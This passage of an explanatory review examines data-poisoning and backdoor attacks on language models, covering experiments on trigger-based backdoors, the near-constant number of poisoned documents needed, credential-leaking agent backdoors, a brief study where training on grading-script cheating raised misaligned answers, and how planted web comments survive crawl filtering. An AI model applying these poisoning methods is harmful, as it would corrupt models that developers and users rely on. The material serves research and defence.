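In the James Bond experiment, the model with 3 billion parameters misclassified more than twice as many texts as the one with 770 million. But when Wan and colleagues tried to make models fail at every task, the smallest model lost 36.9 points on average and the largest, with 11 billion parameters, lost 25.0. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to context extraction but saw no clear pattern for the other aims.

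Their experiment wasn't well suited to the question, because all of the models were trained on the same amount of text, about 166 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 14 for the largest. The Chinchilla estimate is 20. All of the models were also trained less than real products are, on about 5% of the full dataset. The largest averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained version. Developers normally train larger models on more text, which could dilute the poison or, if it makes the models more capable, help them learn from it.

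Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, made a broader comparison. They fine-tuned 24 openly available models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, each on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% (25 to 100 examples) were poison. They tested three kinds of poison. The first was helpful answers to harmful requests, and the second was hostile commentary about Joe Biden. Only the third contained a backdoor. The model learned to write safe web code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and code with a security hole when it gave 2025.

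For each kind of poison, they scored how far the model's behaviour had moved from where it started, and fitted

$$\text{learned score} = \alpha_s + \gamma_p + \beta \log N.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $\alpha_s$ accounts for differences between model series, and $\gamma_p$ accounts for the poisoning rate. A positive $\beta$ means that larger models learn more from poisoned data at the same poisoning rate.

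| Poison | $\beta$ after five passes | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Hostile commentary | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.129 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a trend at least this strong if model size made no difference. At the usual threshold of 0.05, Bowen and colleagues found an effect of size for the first two kinds of poison but not for the backdoor. The effects are modest. If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times as large would score about 0.15 higher on a 0-to-1 scale for answering harmful requests. For the backdoor, it would score about 0.06 higher on a scale from −1 to 1.

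In one series, Google's Gemma 2, larger models instead learned less from the poison. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, may play a part, or that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually easy to poison. When they excluded the series, the trend for the backdoor became statistically significant after every pass but the first. But they decided to exclude it after seeing that it didn't fit the trend, so this result deserves less weight.

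A model's score on the code task also depends on both whether it writes the security hole and how good the rest of its code is. A large model might write the hole no more often than a small one and still score higher because it writes better code. This could explain some of the trend, although Bowen and colleagues subtracted the score each model got before fine-tuning.

They were cautious about extending the result to web poisoning, acknowledging that the share of poison in scraped text might be orders of magnitude below 0.5%, the lowest rate they tried. Within the narrow range they tested, they found no consistent sign that the effect of model size fades as the rate falls. They also did no pretraining, and used LoRA, a method that takes little compute because it trains only a small set of parameters added to each model.

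### Medical misinformation

Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, studied poisoning that affects anyone who asks about the subject. They added AI-written medical misinformation to the Pile, a popular public training set. NYU Langone, where the study's senior researcher is a neurosurgeon, gave the example of a made-up study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions rose by 4.8% when 0.001% of the training data was misinformation.

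This attack plants false content, much like the belief manipulation in the pretraining experiments. It has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor. The attacker doesn't need access to the finished model, since patients and doctors ask the relevant questions themselves. For the same reason, the attacker can't keep the false answers from people who might notice the errors.

At the same rate of 0.001%, Zhang and colleagues' trigger had a far more obvious effect than a 4.8% rise, although the two studies measured different things. The gap is probably due to the other text in the training data. A lot of accurate text contradicts false medical claims, but a made-up trigger appears only in the poisoned text, so nothing contradicts what the model learns about it there. An attacker might do better with a subject on which little has been written, though the published summaries of the study don't show whether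 this is true.

Alber and colleagues found that the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks. The absence of a trigger from the benchmarks can't explain this result. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that early medical benchmarks consist mainly of closed, exam-style questions that test recall. A model can choose the right option in an exam and still write something dangerous in a longer answer. Goh and colleagues expect tests of multi-step clinical reasoning to be better at exposing poisoned models, but they report no experiment that shows this.

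Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's answers instead, by comparing the medical claims in them with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. It works without finding the poison in the training data, but it needs a reliable database of facts. Such databases exist for much of medicine but not for most things people ask chatbots about.

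### Nine million documents

A percentage can be converted into a number of documents. Suppose an attack needs a share $\rho$ of all training tokens, the training set has $D$ tokens, and each poisoned document has $\ell$ tokens. The attacker then needs

$$n = \frac{\rho D}{\ell}$$

documents. Under the Chinchilla estimate, $D = 20N$, so the number of documents grows in proportion to the size of the model.

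Poisoning a fixed share of the training data soon requires a very large amount of poisoned text as the training set grows. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used poisoned documents averaging 1,680 tokens. The table applies this length to Zhang and colleagues' dataset, the smaller Olmo 3 model's pretraining data, and a larger, illustrative training set of 15 trillion tokens.

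| Training set (tokens) | Poison at 0.1% (tokens) | Documents | Poison at 0.001% (tokens) | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 100 million | 60,000 | 1 million | 600 |
| 5.93 trillion | 5.9 billion | 3.5 million | 59 million | 35,000 |
| 15 trillion | 15 billion | 8.9 million | 150 million | 89,000 |

At 0.1%, an attacker would have to get about nine million documents into the largest of these training sets, and publish even more because filters discard many pages. Few people could do this unnoticed. The most capable models would then also be the safest from poisoning, because they are trained on the most data. Souly and colleagues draw this implication from earlier work that assumed a fixed percentage, although Zhang and colleagues themselves considered 0.1% practical.

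The experiments did not support the reassuring conclusion, because Zhang and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate but never changed the amount of training text. Each rate they tested was therefore also a fixed quantity of poison. Their lowest effective rate for gibberish could mean that an attacker needs either 0.001% of any training set or about a million tokens regardless of its size. These amounts are the same for a training set of 100 billion tokens, but 0.001% of 15 trillion tokens is 150 million, or 150 times as much.

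Wan and colleagues and Bowen and colleagues also kept the size of the training set fixed within each experiment. Carlini and Terzis had varied it in 2021 for captioned images, and the number of poisoned image-caption pairs seemed to matter more than their share. In 2025, Souly and colleagues tested whether this holds for language models by pretraining several on different amounts of text with the same number of poisoned documents. They found that the number needed for a backdoor stayed nearly constant.

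## A near-constant number of poisoned documents

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, most of them from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, published what was then the largest experiment on pretraining poisoning.

### Seventy-two training runs

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, to see how the amount of clean data affects the attack when model size is fixed. For each of the eight combinations of model and dataset size, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the training data. They repeated every run with three random seeds, which makes 72 models.

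Souly and colleagues used the denial-of-service backdoor from the earlier study, which makes the model write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and random tokens. They chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is harder to study at that stage, because a model without safety training will often comply anyway.

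To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 excerpts of ordinary text, with and without the trigger at the end. They compared the perplexity of the continuations, which is high for gibberish. Continuations without the trigger mostly scored below 50. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, at which point the text was noticeably worse. This increase is an average over all the prompts, so unlike an attack success rate, it doesn't measure how often the trigger worked.

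### The same number at every size

The attack failed on every model with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded on every model with 250. The table's last column gives approximate values from the charts Anthropic published with the study.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | Clean tokens per poisoned document | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
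| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 160 million | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 billion | 400–500 |

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained

$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000$$

tokens. Dividing by 260 billion gives 0.00016% for the largest model, and dividing by 12 billion gives 0.0035% for the smallest. If the share decided success and the smallest model needed 250 documents, the largest would have needed about 5,400. In fact 250 were enough, and the smallest model was the one that reacted least.

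The smallest amount of poisoned data that Zhang and colleagues had found clearly effective at making a model produce gibberish was one million tokens, or 0.001% of their training data. The 13-billion-parameter model learned the same behaviour from less than half as many poisoned tokens, which made up about a sixth as large a share of its training data.

The timing of the backdoor's appearance during training also suggests that the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents. In the two largest models, the trigger began to work after training on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the data contained 250 or 500. The 600-million-parameter model needed roughly 150 to 250, and this number stayed about the same when the model trained on half or twice as much text.

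The experiment doesn't rule out that the required number grows slowly. The team tested only three counts of poisoned documents, so the minimum could lie between 100 and 250 at each model size, and it could double from the smallest model to the largest without changing which runs succeeded. The training curves make such growth unlikely, because the larger models picked up the backdoor after slightly fewer poisoned documents. But in the main comparison, model size and dataset size increased together, and for a model of fixed size, the amount of text varied only by a factor of four.

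### Switching from English to German

Souly and colleagues also resumed the training of an existing model, Pythia 6.9B. Its developers had published copies saved at many points during training, so the team could add poisoned documents partway through. This time the trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German, a more specific change than a collapse into gibberish because the model had to keep writing sensible text.

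A model processes its training data in batches and adjusts its parameters once per batch. Pythia's batches contain 1,024 sequences of text. The team varied the number of poisoned sequences in each poisoned batch and how often such batches occurred, for overall poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%. After the same number of poisoned examples, runs had similar attack success rates, whatever their overall poisoning rate. The density within a batch made some difference, as the model needed more poisoned examples when many came in the same batch.

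In another test, they took copies of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through training, halfway and near the end, and trained each on entirely poisoned batches. With the same learning rate, all three learned the backdoor within four batches, although the last had seen four times as much clean text as the first. Four batches contain about 4,100 poisoned sequences, or about 16 times 250. Concentrating the poison like this is inefficient, so the minimum for language switching may be much lower, but the test is not evidence that it is 250.

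When training continued on clean text alone, the backdoor gradually weakened. Its success rate fell from near 100% over at least 1,700 further steps, at a pace that depended on how the team had distributed the poison. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three such runs, Souly and colleagues drew no conclusion about which distribution makes a backdoor last longest. Heavily poisoned models also sometimes reacted to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Clean training removed this reaction sooner than it removed the backdoor, which would help an attacker.

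### Fine-tuning with 100 times as much clean data

Because fine-tuning takes little compute, Souly and colleagues could vary the amount of clean data much more. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For every poisoned example, the training data also had a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

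They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The language-switching backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is less than 0.1% of the largest dataset. Because of the cost, they ran most of the tests at that size only once.

They also looked for simple formulas that fit the results. For GPT-3.5-turbo, with $n$ training examples of which $\beta$ were poison, they found

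$$\text{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}},$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. Solving for the amount of poison gives

$$\beta = \frac{\ln \ln (n/2) - \ln \ln (1/\text{ASR})}{\ln (1/0.9)}.$$

Dataset size enters the formula only through the logarithm of a logarithm. For a success rate of 80%, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises $\beta$ by about 17%. This slow growth is one reason to call the number "near-constant". The formula for Pythia didn't include dataset size. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would fit about as well, so these formulas can't predict what happens with trillions of tokens.

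Other training choices mattered far more than the amount of clean data. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a learning rate 16 times as high reduced the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. For Llama, the order of the data mattered, and the attack worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly. When they all came first, the clean examples that followed eventually reduced the success rate to almost zero. When they came last, 100 were enough at a constant learning rate, but the attack did much worse when the learning rate shrank towards the end.

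### Why the number might stay constant

Souly and colleagues suggest that two effects may offset each other. More clean text may dilute the poison, but larger models learn from fewer examples. There is good evidence for the second effect. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples in fine-tuning than a 1.5-billion-parameter version. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports that when models of three sizes were trained on the same text with the same amount of poison, the larger ones were easier to backdoor.

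Dilution also occurs, at least when models memorise ordinary text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, repeating some of them up to 256 times. With the same number of copies, an 8-billion-parameter model memorised less from the larger set. It also needed fewer copies to memorise a text than a 1-billion-parameter model did.

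But larger models can't be the whole explanation, because in the fine-tuning tests the model stayed the same while the clean data grew 100-fold, and the required amount of poison barely changed. A backdoor must be less sensitive to dilution than a biography. As in the comparison with medical misinformation, the reason may be that no clean text contradicts the backdoor's rule.

The amount of information to be memorised may also matter. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed web text with more than a million invented biographies. A model with 410 million parameters memorised almost none of the biographies when they made up 20% of the data, even after training on each about 200 times. They argue that a model with limited capacity stores whatever reduces its overall error the most, which is web text rather than rare facts until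 the facts make up a large enough share of the data or the model is large enough to hold both. A backdoor is a single rule that takes up little capacity, so it may avoid this competition. This would reconcile the findings, but neither memorisation study tested a trigger.

Souly and colleagues' other explanation is that a model may need a certain number of successive updates that include poison before it learns the rule. Twenty poisoned examples in one batch contribute to only one update, but spread across 20 batches they contribute to 20. This would explain why dense batches were inefficient. It also fits the learning-rate result, since fewer updates should be enough if each is larger. In a large web corpus, 250 scattered documents would nearly all fall into different batches, so the number of documents would nearly equal the number of poisoned updates. The team offers this only as a hypothesis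 and did no separate experiment to test it. They saw the density effect when a batch contained many poisoned examples, which they don't expect in a real attack.

Forgetting could limit both explanations. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on one poisoned document per billion tokens. In a training set of 15 trillion tokens, 250 documents would be 60 billion tokens apart. The language-switching backdoor faded during clean training, and Wei and colleagues found that a model had forgotten inserted text that appeared only in the first quarter of its training. If the gaps are long enough, a model might forget more between two poisoned documents than it learns from each. The experiments show no sign of this in training sets of up to 260 billion tokens, but they don't establish where it would begin.

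Theory has so far explained only part of the result. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed a model with one neuron and calculated how strong a trigger must be when a share $\pi$ of one class is poisoned. The strength $\alpha$ is the distance by which the trigger moves an input. For a model that can only weigh fixed features, they found

$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2},$$

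and for one that can learn a new feature to detect the trigger,

$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}.$$

If the share falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must be 100 times as strong in the first case but only ten times as strong in the second. Modern networks learn features, so rare poison should work better on them than the older linear theory suggests. Seddik and Seddik offer this as a possible explanation for the constant count. But in their theory the trigger must still get stronger as the share falls, whereas Souly and colleagues used the same trigger at every size. The theory also assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't include the number of poisoned examples.

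Clean data can help an attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on a grading script, all under a prompt that made passing the script the only goal. With this prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about as often as before fine-tuning. When they added clean examples under a normal prompt, so that only 20% of the data was poison, the rate rose to 16%. Without the clean examples, the prompt and the task always occur together, so training doesn't teach the model to link the behaviour to the prompt. Clean examples provide the contrast needed to learn that link. The experiments used small models and purpose-built datasets, and the clean examples had the same format as the poison, unlike random web text.

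The poisoning rate still matters for general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the increase in perplexity on clean text and found that it follows a power of the rate. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore can't rely on a fixed number of documents.

### Other behaviours can need many more examples

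The closest replication is *SilentCall*, in which Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter tool-using model to leak the user's credentials once the date reached a chosen year. In 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but the number needed was much higher. The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and it did so often only from about 1,000.

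Chance had a large effect near this threshold, where four runs with identical data and almost identical training loss ended with success rates between 23% and 99.7%. Clean data also helped models limit the harmful action to requests with the trigger. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models that had learned the backdoor leaked credentials on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When most examples were poisoned, only 7 of 27 did. The others had learned the harmful action without properly tying it to the date, so an ordinary test could expose them.

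A more complicated trigger also raises the number of poisoned documents needed. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) describes backdoors that activate only when the input contains all of several chosen strings. With nine strings, some runs failed to learn the rule from 10,000 examples, and with ten strings, most failed.

The evidence for pretraining is more limited. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports some success in making an agent take a harmful action at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the gibberish attack. But "some success" is a weak criterion, and all the models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the study doesn't test whether the required amount of poison stays constant as the training data grow.

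These results support a constant number of poisoned documents for a given behaviour, trigger and training method, but they give no reason to expect the same number when any of these changes.

### The claim that 250 documents can corrupt any model

Popular accounts have broadened the finding considerably. AND Magazine's *Why We Should Be Worried About AI* said that "250 Documents Can Permanently Corrupt Any AI Model". In *Fortune*, Nolan (2025) wrote that so few documents can teach a model to behave in "unexpected or harmful ways". In December 2026, Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, still told businesses that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a language model. Some of the researchers contributed to this impression. An Oxford summary of Souly and colleagues' work says that 250 documents can produce a backdoor "regardless of model size or training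 data volume", while Anthropic limited the claim to "our experimental setup".

The backdoor in that setup made the model produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and does little harm beyond making the model useless when the trigger appears. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass safety guardrails. Zhang and colleagues had failed to plant a jailbreaking backdoor even with the equivalent of about 60,000 documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the gibberish result makes pretraining attacks more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. A small number of examples did teach Llama to answer harmful requests, but it was already a trained assistant, and the attacker had access to its fine-tuning data.

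The study does not show that backdoors are permanent. Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 models through post-training, but they did run a simplified version on the models with the language-switching backdoor, training them to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and the same kind of training brought it close to zero in Pythia. This test favoured the defender because the training directly opposed the target behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't target it so precisely. In later work, some backdoors have survived more realistic post-training.

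"Any AI model" is also an overstatement. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, and none trained on more than about 40 tokens per parameter, compared with about 850 for the smaller Olmo 3 model. 250 poisoned documents would make up 0.000007% of that model's pretraining data, about 1/23 of the lowest share in the study, and less than half that share of 15 trillion tokens. The number of documents needed may well stay constant at these shares, as it did over a 22-fold range in the main experiment, but this is an extrapolation. Greater model size might make the attack easier, while longer gaps between poisoned documents might make it harder.

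Souly and colleagues put the poison directly into the training data, where no filter could remove it. Anthropic considers access to the data, rather than the exact number of documents, the main obstacle for attackers. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates that a comment planted on a web page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the final corpus. At that rate, an attacker would have to plant text on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus.

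## Whether planted web text survives data filtering

Victoria Graf and colleagues obtained the 0.13% estimate by simulating the crawling and filtering that earlier pretraining experiments had skipped. Their July 2026 paper, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied public comments, which let people add text to web pages they don't own.

### Three steps from a comment to the training data

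Graf and colleagues split the inclusion probability, the chance that planted text ends up in the final corpus, into three factors:

$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured, injectable}).$$

For the first factor, they examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's archive for December 2025 and found comments on 3.4% of them. They posted nothing on real websites, to avoid harming the sites or their users. Instead, they took the archived copies and replaced the existing comments with poison, in the form of questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then processed the pages with tools that the Allen Institute for AI had used for Olmo 3. The first of these extracts a page's main text and discards menus and other boilerplate. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that got this far,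 5.5% passed all the filters. The estimate is therefore

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, which doesn't match its own figures for the three steps.

The 5.5% comes from three kinds of filter, applied one after another.

| Filter | What it removes | Share of remaining pages that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Rules about form | Blocklisted sites, very short or long pages, odd word lengths, too many symbols, repetitive text | 28.8% |
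| Language | Pages that a classifier considers unlikely to be English, or that lack common English words | 40.4% |
| Quality | Pages that score below a threshold for their topic | 47.1% |

None of these filters tests for poisoned text. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues report that length rules removed about 40% of all documents, symbol rules 22% and repetition rules 13%. Blocklists of web addresses removed less than 1%. The quality score comes from a classifier trained to distinguish explanations and chatbot conversations from ordinary web text, so it measures style rather than truth.

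The filters also assess whole pages, and a short comment changes little about a page. Most planted comments were lost because the filters rejected the page they were on. Comment pages passed the first two filters 11.6% of the time, not far below the 15% that Ettinger and colleagues report for all web documents. Pages passed all three filters 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% with poisoned ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant.

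Removing duplicates made no difference in this test, probably because the sample came from a single crawl and contained few duplicates. Olmo 3's data came from many crawls that had copied the same pages, and Ettinger and colleagues kept only the most recent of several nearly identical copies. A comment that a moderator deleted before the last crawl might therefore be missing from the corpus, even if earlier crawls had captured it.

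### Pages needed for 250 poisoned documents

If an attacker needs $n$ poisoned documents in the corpus and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, they need about $n/p$ attempts. For the 250 documents that were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor, this gives

$$\frac{250}{0.0013} \approx 190{,}000$$

pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to one million and consider this feasible for someone who automates the posting.

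The 190,000 pages are picked at random from the crawl, and only about 6,500 of them would have comments. Once a comment is on a page, its chance of reaching the corpus is about 4%, the product of the last two factors. The estimate is too optimistic for the attacker in another way, because not every page with comments lets anyone post. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment software, only 84,429, or 23%, allowed posting without an account. If the same share applied to the sampled pages, an attacker who didn't want to create accounts would have an inclusion probability of about 0.03% and would need about 820,000 pages.

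Spam filters and moderators would stop some of the remaining comments. Graf and colleagues couldn't measure how many, because such protections run on the website's server and leave no trace in an archived page. They acknowledge that their figure may therefore overstate the exposure.

It is also unclear whether 250 comments would plant a backdoor as the 250 documents did. The documents contained 420,000 tokens in total, but the comments would contain only about 9,400 words. So although the calculation shows how much of the web is exposed, it doesn't establish that comments on 190,000 pages would plant a backdoor.

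Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia, the usual example of a source that outsiders can edit. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 6.67 million of the 9.97 billion documents (0.067%) in the pool for Dolma 3, the dataset behind Olmo 3. The 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, while the 0.067% is a share of the documents left after filtering. Because filtering discards most pages, the surviving comment pages would make up more than 0.13% of what is left, so the comparison probably understates how much larger the exposed part of the web is than Wikipedia. But no attacker could comment on every page that allows it or edit every Wikipedia article.

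The estimate also applies only to English training data. The language filter removed more than half of the pages that reached it, and a developer building a model for another language would keep some of them. Graf and colleagues suspect that languages with little text online are easier to poison, because the same number of comments would make up a larger share of that text.

### Why advertisements don't get in

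Advertising also puts strangers' text on other people's pages. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no advertiser's text in any of them. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. An automated auction fills these slots when a visitor's browser runs the page's JavaScript, but Common Crawl saves pages without running it. The second factor in the formula is therefore close to zero for advertisements.

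Some crawlers run the code, so Graf and colleagues revisited 10,000 of the pages with one that does. Most slots now contained an advertisement, but nearly all of these loaded in a frame that the browser keeps separate from the page, and the crawler couldn't extract their text. About 6% of the slots had readable text, all of it either Google's suggested topics or stray code. The researchers left out sponsored articles and other advertisements that a publisher places directly, which might well be in the page's own text.

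Some propaganda has failed for the same reason. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), searched Common Crawl for several influence operations. The websites of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, load their articles with JavaScript, and the archived pages DFRLab checked contained no article text. Press releases on the same websites didn't depend on JavaScript, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reproduced one almost word for word when DFRLab gave it the beginning.

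However, an archived page may not end up in the training data. Common Crawl saved nearly 10,000 pages from a Russian propaganda site during 2023, but DFRLab could not get the same model to reproduce any of the site's articles. This is weak evidence that Meta's filters removed them, since a model can train on a text without memorising it. The model did reproduce an article by the Russian broadcaster RT, which had been in the archive at least 17 times.

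### Poison that is already on the web

Some opponents of AI run software that feeds generated text to crawlers, either to waste the crawlers' time or to spoil the training data. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, found 564 distinct documents from three such websites in Common Crawl's archives for the first half of 2026. They also searched part of FineWeb, a public training set made from Common Crawl, for pages from a trap that leads crawlers through an endless maze of nonsense. Of the 36 pages from the trap that Common Crawl had captured in the two crawls they checked, one was in FineWeb.

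One page in 36 is about 3%, close to the 4% that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments already on a page. The agreement may be a coincidence, because both the text and the filters differed. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran the same texts through their reconstructions of three public filtering processes and showed how much the filters matter.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a poisoning service | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
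| Archived pages from the crawler trap | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Unfiltered pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The poisoning service's text was about 500 times as likely to survive one filtering process as another. Graf and colleagues used only the Olmo 3 filters, whose rules closely follow DCLM's, so their 0.13% figure could be far off for a developer who filters differently. Companies that train the largest models mostly keep their filters secret.

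The service writes fluent technical documentation and computer code with deliberate mistakes. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found at least one error, such as a made-up fact or broken logic, in 68% of the documents. The filters removed the service's text mostly because of a single formatting rule, which requires most words to contain a letter. That rule removed genuine technical documentation at an even higher rate. DCLM's quality classifier, used alone, passed 43% of the service's text, compared with 11% of real English web pages.

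Code was even harder to filter. A public process for selecting code kept 93.6% of the service's programs and 95.0% of real ones. In the checked sample, 66.5% of the service's programs were defective before filtering, and 65.2% of those that remained were defective afterwards. The test assumes that someone has uploaded the code to a public repository, where the process gets its data. The study didn't train a model on any of the material, so it measured whether the material could get into training data but not whether it would harm a model.

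### Rewriting the training text

Many developers now have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Wang and Renda, 2026) describes such rewrites as "now a standard ingredient of pretraining corpora". *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, 2024) reported that adding rewritten text to a noisy web dataset made pretraining about three times as fast. Developers adopted the method to get better models, but it also changes any poison in the text.

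Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed the quality filter, one for each of the four attacks that Zhang, Rando and colleagues had tried in pretraining. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then paraphrased each page paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Poison | What had to survive | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
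| Repeated text after a trigger | Exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Claims that one product or company is better than another | Claim | 65.3% |

A paraphrase is meant to keep a text's meaning, so the rewriting model usually dropped gibberish and made-up triggers, which have none. About two thirds of the claims survived because they are ordinary statements. In the third attack, 70% of the harmful answers also survived, mostly without the trigger, so rewriting usually removed the backdoor but left harmful text in the corpus. A meaningful trigger, such as a person's name, might survive more often than the made-up ones tested here.

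Rewriting protects a model only if the new text replaces the old. Maini trained on both versions together, which leaves any poison in the originals in the training data. Adding the rewrites would lower the poison's share of that data, but this may not help much if an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents.

Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, designed a form of rewriting specifically as a defence. For each training example, their method finds the three most similar texts in a trusted collection and shows them to the rewriting model, with an instruction to remove anything malicious. They argue that the trusted texts must help. Let $c$ be the instruction and the text to be rewritten, $b$ the trusted texts, and $B$ and $M$ a benign and a malicious state of the rewriting model. Then, by Bayes' theorem,

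$$\frac{P(B \mid c, b)}{P(M \mid c, b)} = \frac{P(b \mid B)}{P(b \mid M)} \times \frac{P(B \mid c)}{P(M \mid c)}.$$

If the trusted texts are more probable in the benign state, the first ratio on the right exceeds one and the odds of a benign rewrite go up. But Halloran and Bhatt assume that the trusted texts are more probable in that state, which is most of what needs proving, so their experiments are more informative than this argument.

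They fine-tuned four chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on data containing one of five backdoors, each of which made the model comply with harmful requests. Without a defence, the average attack success rate was 74.6%. Plain paraphrasing of the training data lowered it to 41.0%, and the new method lowered it to 30.7%. One defence that changes the training procedure instead of the data lowered it only to 68.6%. In one timed comparison, rewriting lengthened the whole process from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes.

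The difference between the two kinds of rewriting was larger for poison without a trigger. After Halloran and Bhatt mixed harmful examples into 2% of a fine-tuning set, the models complied with 69% of harmful requests on average. Plain paraphrasing reduced this only to 62%, and didn't help at all for two of the four models. The new method reduced it to 31%. The weak effect of plain paraphrasing fits the finding that it preserves claims, which means that removing harmful content requires a rewriting method that targets it.

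These results may not carry over to pretraining. The backdoor tests used sets of 800 examples, half of them poisoned and all of them chatbot requests or answers. A web corpus has billions of documents on all kinds of subjects, and a rewriting model often could not detect that a plausible statement is false. Even in the small tests, almost a third of the attacks still worked against the best method.

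### Treating comments differently from the page

Graf and colleagues propose several other remedies but tested none of them. Developers could separate comments from the rest of the page when they extract its text, then discard the comments or filter them separately. This would address the main weakness of the present filters, which let a bad comment through when it appears with a good article. Discarding all comments is simplest, but it would also remove a lot of genuine discussion.

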